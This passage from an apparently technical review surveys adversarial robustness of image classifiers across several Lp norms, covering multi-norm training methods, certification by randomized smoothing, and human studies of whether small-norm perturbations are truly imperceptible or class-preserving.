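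Combining the features in one classifier doesn't solve the problem. If the L∞ attacker lowers every weak feature by 2η on inputs with label +1, the weak features then have mean −η, and x₀ is still +1 with probability p₀. If the L1 attacker reverses x₀ on inputs with label −1, those inputs also have weak features with mean −η, and x₀ is +1 with probability p₀.

The two sets of attacked inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels. If a classifier labels 70% of them +1, it is wrong on 30% of the inputs from the L∞ attack and 70% of those from the L1 attack. The two error rates always add to 100%, and the same argument works with the labels exchanged. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%. A classifier that always answers +1 has an average error of exactly 50%.

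The result depends on the budgets as well as the data. If the L∞ budget in the example falls from 0.06 to 0.015, the mean of the sum under attack is still 150. The weak features then give the right label about 93% of the time, and an L1 attack with a budget of 2 barely affects them. Tramèr and Boneh also stress that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so experiments are needed to measure how large the conflict is for images.

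Their MNIST results suggest a large conflict between the norms. They trained networks against each norm separately and against all three together, using either the average loss over the three attacks or only the loss from the worst attack on each image. The last column gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under every attack.

| Training | L1 of 10 | L2 of 2 | L∞ of 0.3 | All three |
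|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | 12.1 | 11.3 | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| Average of the three | 53.9 | 58.3 | 76.7 | 49.9 |
| Worst of the three | 62.6 | 56.0 | 71.7 | 52.4 |

If one network matched the best specialist in every norm, and its failures overlapped as much as possible, it would score 71.8% in the last column. The best network scored 52.4%.

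Masked gradients account for part of this gap. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and the L∞-trained network learned filters that ignore any pixel value below about 0.3. Unlike an L∞ attack, an L1 or L2 attack can push a black pixel past that threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. The networks trained on all three norms learned similar filters, and they seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks until tested with attacks that need no gradients.

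The conflict was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. Training on the worse of the two attacks gave 61.1% accuracy against both, compared with an upper limit of 66.2% set by the models trained against a single attack.

### Attacks that mix norms

An attacker can combine different kinds of perturbation in one image. Tramèr and Boneh built attacks that add an L∞ perturbation limited to a fraction β of the L∞ budget to an L1 perturbation limited to a fraction 1 − β of the L1 budget.

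Mixing perturbations from two norms doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier. The mixture lowers the score by a weighted average of what the two full-size perturbations would achieve, and an average can't exceed the larger of the two. Mixing helped only slightly against neural networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker had to choose L∞ or L1, and 58.0% when the attacker could mix them.

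The argument fails for rotations, because the effect of a rotation isn't proportional to its angle. Letting an attacker mix L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A model that resists each type of change separately may therefore fail when they are combined.

### Training on several norms at once

Maini and colleagues argued that the conflict on MNIST came partly from the training method. Running three separate attacks ignores that an attacker may make progress by switching between norms. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the norms in every step:

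1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Take one step in the best direction for each norm, and project each result onto that norm's ball.
3. Keep whichever of the three perturbations has the highest loss.

On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% accuracy against all three norms at the same budgets. Maini and colleagues' own versions of worst-norm and average training reached 42.1% and 34.9%. Tramèr and Boneh's networks had reached 52.4% and 49.9% against a different set of attacks, so the improvement over earlier work may be closer to 6 points than 16. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of the MSD settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave more than 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for worst-norm training gave more than 40%.

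On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.03 in L∞, MSD reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-norm training. Croce and Hein retrained the methods and found that MSD no longer had this lead. Their own method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses only L1 and L∞ attacks and applies one of them to each batch. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch.

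| Training | No attack | L1 of 12 | L2 of 0.5 | L∞ of 8/255 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random norm for each batch | 83.9 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| Average of the three | 84.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 40.8 | 40.1 |
| Worst of the three | 80.4 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 44.9 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 53.0 | 66.4 | 43.0 | 42.4 |

All five methods do far better than single-norm training, which reached at most 22.1% in the last column. MSD and worst-norm training perform equally well. A weak L1 attack during training may explain the earlier gap. Maini and colleagues' L1-trained network scored only 7.9% in L1 once they used gradient-free attacks, whereas Croce and Hein's scored 59.5%.

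Croce and Hein left out L2 attacks because of the argument about mixtures. If a linear classifier resists every perturbation in the L1 and L∞ balls, it also resists every weighted average of them. The set of all these averages is called the convex hull, and it contains much larger L2 perturbations than the two balls do. The largest L2 ball that fits in the hull has radius

ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − a + a²) ≈ √(ε₁ · ε∞)

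where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For the customary CIFAR-10 budgets this gives about 0.61, enough to cover the L2 budget of 0.5. The largest L2 ball inside the two balls themselves has a radius of only 0.22.

Deep networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested whether the hull still predicts their L2 robustness. They trained networks with different pairs of budgets that had the same product. The L2 radius from the hull stayed near 0.62, while the radius from the two balls alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The L2 robustness curves were similar for every pair, as the hull predicts.

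E-AT is fast enough to use for adapting existing models. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning runs, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 160 seconds, compared with 306 for MSD, 466 for worst-norm training and 151 for ordinary L∞ training. E-AT chooses L1 or L∞ for each batch in proportion to the model's current error rates, so it trains more often on the norm the model resists less well.

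A large network trained against L∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 65.6% in L∞ and 8.1% in L1. After three epochs of fine-tuning with E-AT, which trains on both L∞ and L1 attacks, it scored 54.3% in L∞, 58.3% in L1 and 51.2% when each image had to withstand L∞, L1 and L2 attacks. Three epochs of L1 training alone raised L1 accuracy to 70.2% but lowered L∞ accuracy to 33.9%. Training against a new norm can therefore reduce robustness to the original one, and continuing to include the original attack limits the loss.

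On ImageNet, one epoch of training with budgets of 255 in L1, 2 in L2 and 4/255 in L∞ raised a vision transformer's accuracy against all three from 2.7% to 26.7%. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have made modest gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks, taken from a curve through the space of possible weights, and routes each image according to its content. On CIFAR-100, it classified 18.2% of images correctly under attacks in all three norms, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 39.7% and 35.8%. It also had the best accuracy on unaltered images.

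*S2O* (2026) takes Jiang and Singh's multi-norm training method and adds a penalty based on how the network's weights vary together. It reports the best accuracy against all three norms at two sets of budgets, one of which is 2/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an L2 size of at most 0.43, so the L∞ ball lies inside the L2 ball. An exact L2 test would therefore already cover the L∞ attack, and a good score at these budgets shows robustness to only two norms. In the other set, with 8/255 in L∞ and 1.5 in L2, the L∞ ball extends outside the L2 ball.

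*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) examines whether the choice of optimiser matters. It trains models with one norm picked at random for each batch, which takes no more compute than single-norm training. In Croce and Hein's comparison, random choice among three norms scored about 4 points below worst-norm training.

Training on more attacks doesn't always make a model more robust overall. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. In total, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. Lp training helped against most of the semantic attacks, which change an image's content or appearance, but training on most of those attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness. A developer who wants broad robustness therefore has to choose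 which attacks to include.

### What can be proved in each norm

All these accuracies could still fall if someone finds a better attack. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

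Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every entry, and the most common label appears with probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label can't change within an L2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p is 84%, the radius is about 0.5. The worst possible network for a given p has a flat boundary between the labels. Only noise at right angles to that boundary can change the label, so the boundary lies exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input. The formula treats all other labels as one class, and a version that uses the runner-up's probability can give a larger radius.

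An evaluator has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

By the norm inequalities, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet radius is less than one step of an 8-bit image. Certifying the usual L∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet through an L2 certificate would require an L2 radius of about 6.1, and therefore noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, even if every noisy sample gets the same label. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise this strong obscures the image.

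Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, at a fixed noise level, the largest L∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in the input. This holds whatever the shape of the noise distribution, as long as every entry gets independent noise from the same distribution. An L∞ attacker can shift every entry slightly, and together these shifts become easy to distinguish from noise as n grows.

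This barrier applies to smoothing but not to all proof methods. Other methods calculate the range of values each neuron can take when every pixel varies within ±ε, which suits L∞ directly. In deep networks, these ranges tend to become too wide to be useful unless developers train the network to keep them narrow. Croce and Hein write that provable defences are still limited to rather simple convolutional networks.

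Uniform noise between −λ and λ suits L1. Shifting an image by δ changes the probability of any label by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), because the distributions of the two noisy images overlap in all but at most that share. If the most common label has probability p, it therefore stays the same within an L1 radius of 2λ(p − ½). This radius can't exceed λ, since p is at most 1, so certifying the usual budget of 12 with this formula would need noise that extends at least 12 times the pixel range in each direction.

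*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) certifies a model against L0 attacks by hiding pixels instead of adding noise. The network classifies many copies of the image, each showing only k randomly chosen pixels, and the most common label is the prediction. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the copies that show at least one of them. Suppose k is 75 out of 1,024 pixels and the correct label appears in 90% of copies. Changing six pixels affects about 37% of the copies, so the correct label keeps at least 53%, still a majority. Changing seven affects about 41%, which could leave it with only 49%, so the guarantee stops at six.

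A proof of robustness in one norm also gives a guarantee in the others, but combining proofs may add little. If a CIFAR-10 classifier provably resists L1 perturbations of size up to 12, the norm inequalities guarantee an L2 radius of 0.217. Adding a proof for L∞ perturbations up to 8/255 raises the L2 radius only to 0.219. The convex hull of the two balls gives a larger radius, which is guaranteed for linear classifiers but is only a rule of thumb for deep networks. Croce and Hein had earlier used the geometry of these balls to train networks with provable robustness in every norm from L1 to L∞, but their method worked only for small networks and fairly small perturbations.

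### How to report robustness to several norms

The most useful single figure is union accuracy, the percentage of images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack in every norm. To compute it, the evaluator has to run every attack on the same images and record which ones fail. If a model resists L1 attacks on images 1, 2 and 3 out of five, and L∞ attacks on images 3, 4 and 5, it scores 60% in each norm but has a union accuracy of 20%.

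Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, and it may be lower. Croce and Hein's L2-trained ResNet-18 scored at least 25.3% in each norm but had a union accuracy of 20.9%. Scionis and colleagues don't report union accuracies, but their single-norm results imply upper limits of 7.8% for C6, 35.7% for C8, 36.0% for C9 and 43.6% for C11. C9 was trained on all three norms but has a lower limit than C11, probably because C11's developers used a newer training method.

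An average over the norms can hide a serious weakness. Croce and Hein's L1-trained network averaged 48.8% but had a union accuracy of 22.1%. Ranking methods by average can also give a different order from ranking them by union accuracy. Random choice of norm and E-AT both averaged 54.2%, ahead of worst-norm training at 53.4%, but worst-norm training had the highest union accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) found the same problem across ten models from RobustBench. Their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points lower than their L∞ accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower.

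Papers don't all use "union accuracy" for the same figure. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "Union" for the average of L2 and L∞ accuracy, which can be higher than the true union accuracy and doesn't include L1.

A report should therefore give union accuracy, accuracy on unaltered images, and accuracy in each norm. It should also state all the budgets and check that no ball lies inside another. The evaluation should include a gradient-free attack in each norm, because a model trained on several norms can have masked gradients in only some of them. Likewise, an image counts toward a certified result only if the evaluator has certified it at the stated budget in every norm.

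## Checking whether a small norm means a small visible change

Researchers use a norm budget instead of human judgement to claim either that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged or that nobody will notice it. Several groups have tested these claims with human participants.

A small norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. If images that are far apart in the norm can look alike, tests within the norm budget miss some attacks that nobody would notice. If images that are close in the norm can look different, a model that keeps its original answer may be wrong about the perturbed image.

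### Similar images with large norms

Suppose a 32 × 32 colour picture is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes a single column, which is 96 entries, each by 1.0, the full range. The change measures 1 in L∞, 9.8 in L2 and 96 in L1. These are about 32, 20 and 8 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, though few people would notice the shift.

The same is true of photographs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 images that were misclassified after a slight rotation and shift, a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both images, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 entries had changed, the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83, and the largest change to any entry was at least 0.87.

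Small rotations and shifts need a separate test, because raising the L∞ bound to 0.87 to cover them would also let an attacker turn every image into the same grey square.

### Different-looking images with small norms

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a small norm is sufficient. They showed images to three groups of people and asked which of ten labels fitted each image best. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples built to fool only a network, and the third saw images at a similar distance from the originals but built to mislead people as well. Each participant labelled 25 images, all of one kind, so nobody could compare an image with its original.

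| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Built to fool the network | Built to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last three columns give the share of answers that matched the original label. Sharif and colleagues report 299 participants in their published abstract but 399 in the full text, with 201 in the L0 study and 99 in each of the others.

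The L0 result is the most convincing. A member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels in each, while JSMA changed about 38 to fool the network but not people. People were confident in their answers to the edited digits, and the majority never chose the original label. An L0 budget large enough for JSMA therefore also lets an attacker draw a different digit.

The other two results depend on large budgets. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the customary 0.5. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit for changes people can't see, so they picked 6 and kept it because people still labelled the ordinary adversarial examples well. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. They took it from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied theirs to preprocessed pixel values, so the two limits aren't equivalent. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make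 it impossible to fool people. Their study shows that these norms can fail at budgets researchers had considered reasonable, but it doesn't show a failure at today's CIFAR-10 budgets.

### When people first notice a change

An image can keep its label and still look altered. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the point at which people notice the change. They also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, about half of them because earlier papers had.

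The researchers used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, with ten patterns of change per photograph. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when the image looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original at any point. Four extra trials contained an obvious change at step 20, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed it by more than two steps, which left 42 of 68 participants.

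If people judged changes by some Lp norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be the same distance from it. The researchers could test this for every p at once. Eight of the patterns change s entries by the same amount a, so the Lp size is

a · s^(1/p)

Two patterns with the same s should therefore have become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is, but they did not. The table gives the median a, in steps of an 8-bit image.

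| Photograph | Noticed sooner | Noticed later |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes: 37 | 288 scattered red values: 62 |
| Panda | All three channels of 96 scattered pixels: 31 | Red channel of 288 scattered pixels: 57.5 |
| Panda | A central square of 101 × 101 pixels: 6 | The whole image: 9.5 |

The last row shows a different kind of failure, in which people noticed the change to the square at a smaller a than the change to the whole image. At equal a, changing the whole image gives an Lp size at least as large as changing the square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda. L0 also fails because it does not depend on a, while people noticed a pattern only once a was large enough.

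In their study, the median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda when its L1 size was 1,068,581 on the 0-to-255 scale. That averages about four steps for each of the 268,203 entries, which matches the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. These participants knew that the image would change and could switch back to the original, so someone who sees only the attacked image would probably notice only larger noise. Even so, a claim that people can't see a change of 4/255 needs more support than the small size of the limit.

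None of the alternatives the researchers tried gave constant values either. They compared how much each measure varied across the just-noticeable images and found that the L3 norm, which attacks rarely use, varied least. That comparison left out every trial in which a participant gave up without seeing a change, so it provides little evidence about the faintest patterns. Three photographs are also too few to recommend L3 in general.

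### Invariance attacks

An ordinary attack changes the model's answer while the true class stays the same. An invariance attack stays within the budget but changes what the image shows, and it succeeds if the model's answer doesn't change.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, start with an extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label. No perturbation can change its answer, so ordinary attacks fail on any image it labels correctly, but it is wrong whenever a perturbation changes that image's true class. A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. It resists most L∞ perturbations, but an attacker can change pixels' grey levels without crossing 0.5 until a person reads a different digit, while the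 black-and-white version stays the same.

They also give a geometric example in which each kind of attack finds errors that the other misses. The points lie on two spheres with the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on, but it calculates the point's distance from the centre using only 490 coordinates. It is still almost always right on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until the ten ignored coordinates account for much of its distance from the centre. The classifier then wrongly places the point on the inner sphere, so this is an ordinary attack. The attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and increase the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier's output stays the same, so this is an invariance attack.

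Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built such attacks for MNIST:

1. Take a digit and all training images of other digits.
2. Rotate and shift those images slightly, which doesn't change what they show, and find the version closest to the original.
3. Change the original towards that version within the budget. For L0, group the changed pixels into clusters and apply only some of the clusters.

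One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Digits that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
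| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 changes altered 25.9 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed 16 pixels for a random target label and 33 for the hardest, so fooling the network and actually changing the digit take about the same number of pixels. The L∞ results also qualify Goodfellow's argument from pairs of digits. His closest pair was 0.76 apart, but about a quarter of the hand-edited digits changed class at 0.3, the standard MNIST budget.

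Jacobsen and colleagues report the same 55% and 21%. The two papers share their authors and apparently the human study, so they aren't independent evidence.

### How a larger training budget can backfire

Suppose the nearest image of another class is 0.35 away from a training image in L∞. A model trained to keep the training image's label for changes up to 0.3 can still give the other image a different label, but one that keeps the label for every change up to 0.4 must misclassify the other image. Some harmless changes may have a size of 0.5, and the model trained at 0.4 isn't guaranteed to keep its label under those. If a harmless change has a larger norm than a change of class, no single budget covers every harmless change and excludes every change of class.

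Tramèr and colleagues tested several MNIST models on the altered digits that people had relabelled. The table gives the percentage of these digits for which each model's prediction matched the new label. Brackets mark attacks outside the norm or budget the defence was meant for.

| Model | L0 attack | L∞ of 0.3 | L∞ of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Binary-ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
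| Trained with PGD, L∞ of 0.3 | (56) | 0 | (16) |
| Trained with PGD, L2 of 2 | (27) | (5) | (19) |

Binary-ABS, a defence that reduces pixels to black and white, had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but its output matched people's labels on only 8% of the relabelled digits at that budget. The undefended network did better than every defence, but it still missed most of the digits at 0.3, where the change is smaller and so less likely to alter a network's prediction. The sets of digits are small, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between defended and undefended models is large in every column.

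The researchers also made a certified model fail, despite a proof that it keeps the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On 100 automated invariance examples at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it is a mistake to assume that the original label is still right after the change.

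In networks trained with PGD, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose from 0 to 0.4. Even at budgets under 0.1, agreement was lower than for the undefended network. The distance argument alone can't explain this, because few digits can change class at such small budgets. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the insensitivity extends beyond the ball used in training.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and nearly black and white, so images like the altered ones don't occur in the data. A model can therefore rely on features that predict the label only within the dataset. For instance, the number of pixels above 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains useful under L∞ noise of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits raised agreement with people, but models trained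 at large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended model.

There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry at L2 distances of 19 and 22, while random noise of the same size was invisible. They also cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. All of these changes exceed the usual ImageNet budgets of 3.0 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞. The problem matters more for developers who train with larger budgets, such as the 32/255 some have tried on CIFAR-10.

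### Distances built to match human vision

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows, and gives identical images a score of 1. It can give low scores to images that look alike and high scores to images that don't. Sharif and colleagues calculated a score of only 0.36 for the slightly rotated horse and its original. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, which is higher than the 0.77 for one of those pictures and a copy of it with random noise added.

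Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much has to move and how far. Applied to positions in an image, it suits small shifts. If one white dot on a black background moves by one pixel, the distance is 1, and if it moves by twenty, the distance is 20, while the L1 size is 2 in both cases. Sen and colleagues tested Wasserstein distance and rejected it, but their formula compares only the two images' distributions of pixel values, so it would give a distance of 0 wherever the dot moved. Their result therefore counts against the version that ignores position, but they did not test the version that includes it.

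LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to two images. Both images go through the same network, and at every layer the method scales the responses at each position to length 1 and adjusts for the size of the layer. The distance is the L2 norm of the difference between the two resulting lists of numbers. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used it in place of an Lp budget. Projection onto an LPIPS budget has no simple formula, so their strongest attack uses a penalty instead. It maximises

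logit margin − λ · max(0, LPIPS − ε)

where the margin is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The penalty is zero within the budget, and the attack adjusts λ until the result stays inside.

One study tested LPIPS against human judgement by showing people two images for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asking whether the images were the same. It collected about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three budgets each. People called identical images different only 4.1% of the time. Across attacks and budgets, the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. L2's correlation was much lower. But these correlations compare averages over whole sets of images, so they don't guarantee that LPIPS is right about any one image.

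This finding is compatible with that of Sen and colleagues, who had rejected network-based distances. They used only the last hidden layer of a different network, without the scaling, and tested hand-made patterns as well as attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks on attacks limited by LPIPS. The spatial attack in the table moves pixels smoothly to nearby positions, and the recolouring attack changes colours consistently across the image. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

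| Training | No attack | L∞ of 8/255 | L2 of 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| LPIPS from the trained network itself | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

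The first two rows show how little Lp training helps against changes that move pixels. LPIPS training does far better on all four attacks together, without using any of them. Its advantage over training on the worst of the four is smaller, and the version with the best combined score loses 12 points on unaltered images, but LPIPS training takes about a quarter of the time. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, LPIPS training reached 32.5% against five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. The researchers didn't train on the worst attack in that test because they thought it would take too much compute.

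Unlike an Lp norm, LPIPS is the output of a neural network, so an attacker can follow its gradient to look for images that it scores wrongly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier papers for its statement that all such learned distances are open to attack. An LPIPS budget may therefore allow visible changes that a determined search would find, even if LPIPS matches human judgement on ordinary attacks.

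A perfect replacement for Lp norms is unlikely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a program could label any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### A measure that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the search for one distance that suits every image. Their measure, projected displacement, scores a change by how far it moves an image towards another class. They call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. If g(u) is the distance to that change, the score of a perturbation δ is

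the largest value, over all unsafe u, of max(δ·u, 0) / g(u)

Suppose the only way to change an image's class is to brighten its first pixel by at least 0.5. Brightening that pixel by 0.25, half the increase needed, gives a score of 0.5. Darkening it by 0.25 or changing any other pixel by 0.25 gives a score of zero. All three changes have the same size in every Lp norm.

Nobody knows the true unsafe directions, so the practical version estimates them from training images with other labels. In the researchers' examples, noise, blur and stronger colour with an L∞ size of 240/255 leave the class unchanged and get low scores. They report that the measure separates safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim, a leading learned distance, without needing a pretrained network. The allowed set is convex, so existing attacks can project onto it, and the researchers adapted AutoAttack this way.

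The measure concerns the image's class, not how visible the change is, so an obvious blur can score close to zero. Because the measure relies on the training images, a change that produces another class in a way unlike any of them could also score low.

### What still speaks for Lp norms

Anyone can calculate an Lp norm exactly, in a fraction of a second, and get the same number. An LPIPS value depends on the network used to compute it, and a projected-displacement score depends on the training set. Projecting onto the usual Lp balls also takes little computation, which makes strong attacks and proofs practical. Muthukumar and colleagues accept that Lp norms are a natural starting point for these reasons, and Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness within Lp balls a useful benchmark.

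The main argument is that a failure within a small ball is also a failure under any wider definition that includes the ball. For example, if a model's robust accuracy is 40% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, its accuracy is at most 40% against an attacker who can make all those changes and also rotate the image. Laidlaw and colleagues' results illustrate this, since their LPIPS attack fooled a network on nearly all the images that an L2 attack could fool it on. The argument assumes that the ball contains only harmless changes, which is reasonable for very small L∞ budgets on photographs but false for 35 changed pixels on a digit. It also doesn't let us infer from high accuracy within the ball any lower limit on accuracy against the wider attacker.

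Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers are almost never limited to imperceptible changes. They looked for a deployed system whose attackers would need to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing any machine learning.

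These examples are from 2018, and Gilmer and colleagues describe them as rough sketches. Even as sketches, they put the burden of proof on anyone who presents an Lp score as a measure of security. The argument doesn't affect the use of Lp norms to find errors, and Gilmer and colleagues grant that a sufficiently small Lp change leaves an input indistinguishable from the original. An evaluator can therefore treat a low Lp score as proof of a weakness and a high one as a result about that norm and budget only.

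### A practical check

An evaluator should start by comparing the attacked images side by side with their originals, enlarging them if they are as small as those in CIFAR-10. A random sample shows what is typical. Adding images with small objects or plain backgrounds also helps, because a perturbation of a given norm changes their appearance the most.

Next, the evaluator shows 100 attacked images to one group of people and the originals to another, and asks both groups to label them, with "none of these" as an option. If no image's majority label changes, the true rate of changed labels could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This test covers only the images the attack produced, not every image the budget allows. The two sets can differ widely. In Sharif and colleagues' L0 study, accuracy was 97% on one and 3% on the other. To test the budget, the evaluator has to try to change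 each image's class within it, by hand or by moving the image towards its nearest neighbour from another class. A claim that people won't notice the attack needs the same-or-different test instead, with some identical pairs to measure false alarms.

The report should also include a second measure with different weaknesses. For visibility, this could be LPIPS, with the network named and scores for cropping or JPEG compression given for comparison. For robustness, accuracy under small rotations and shifts is a good choice because these changes are easy to test and far exceed every customary Lp budget.
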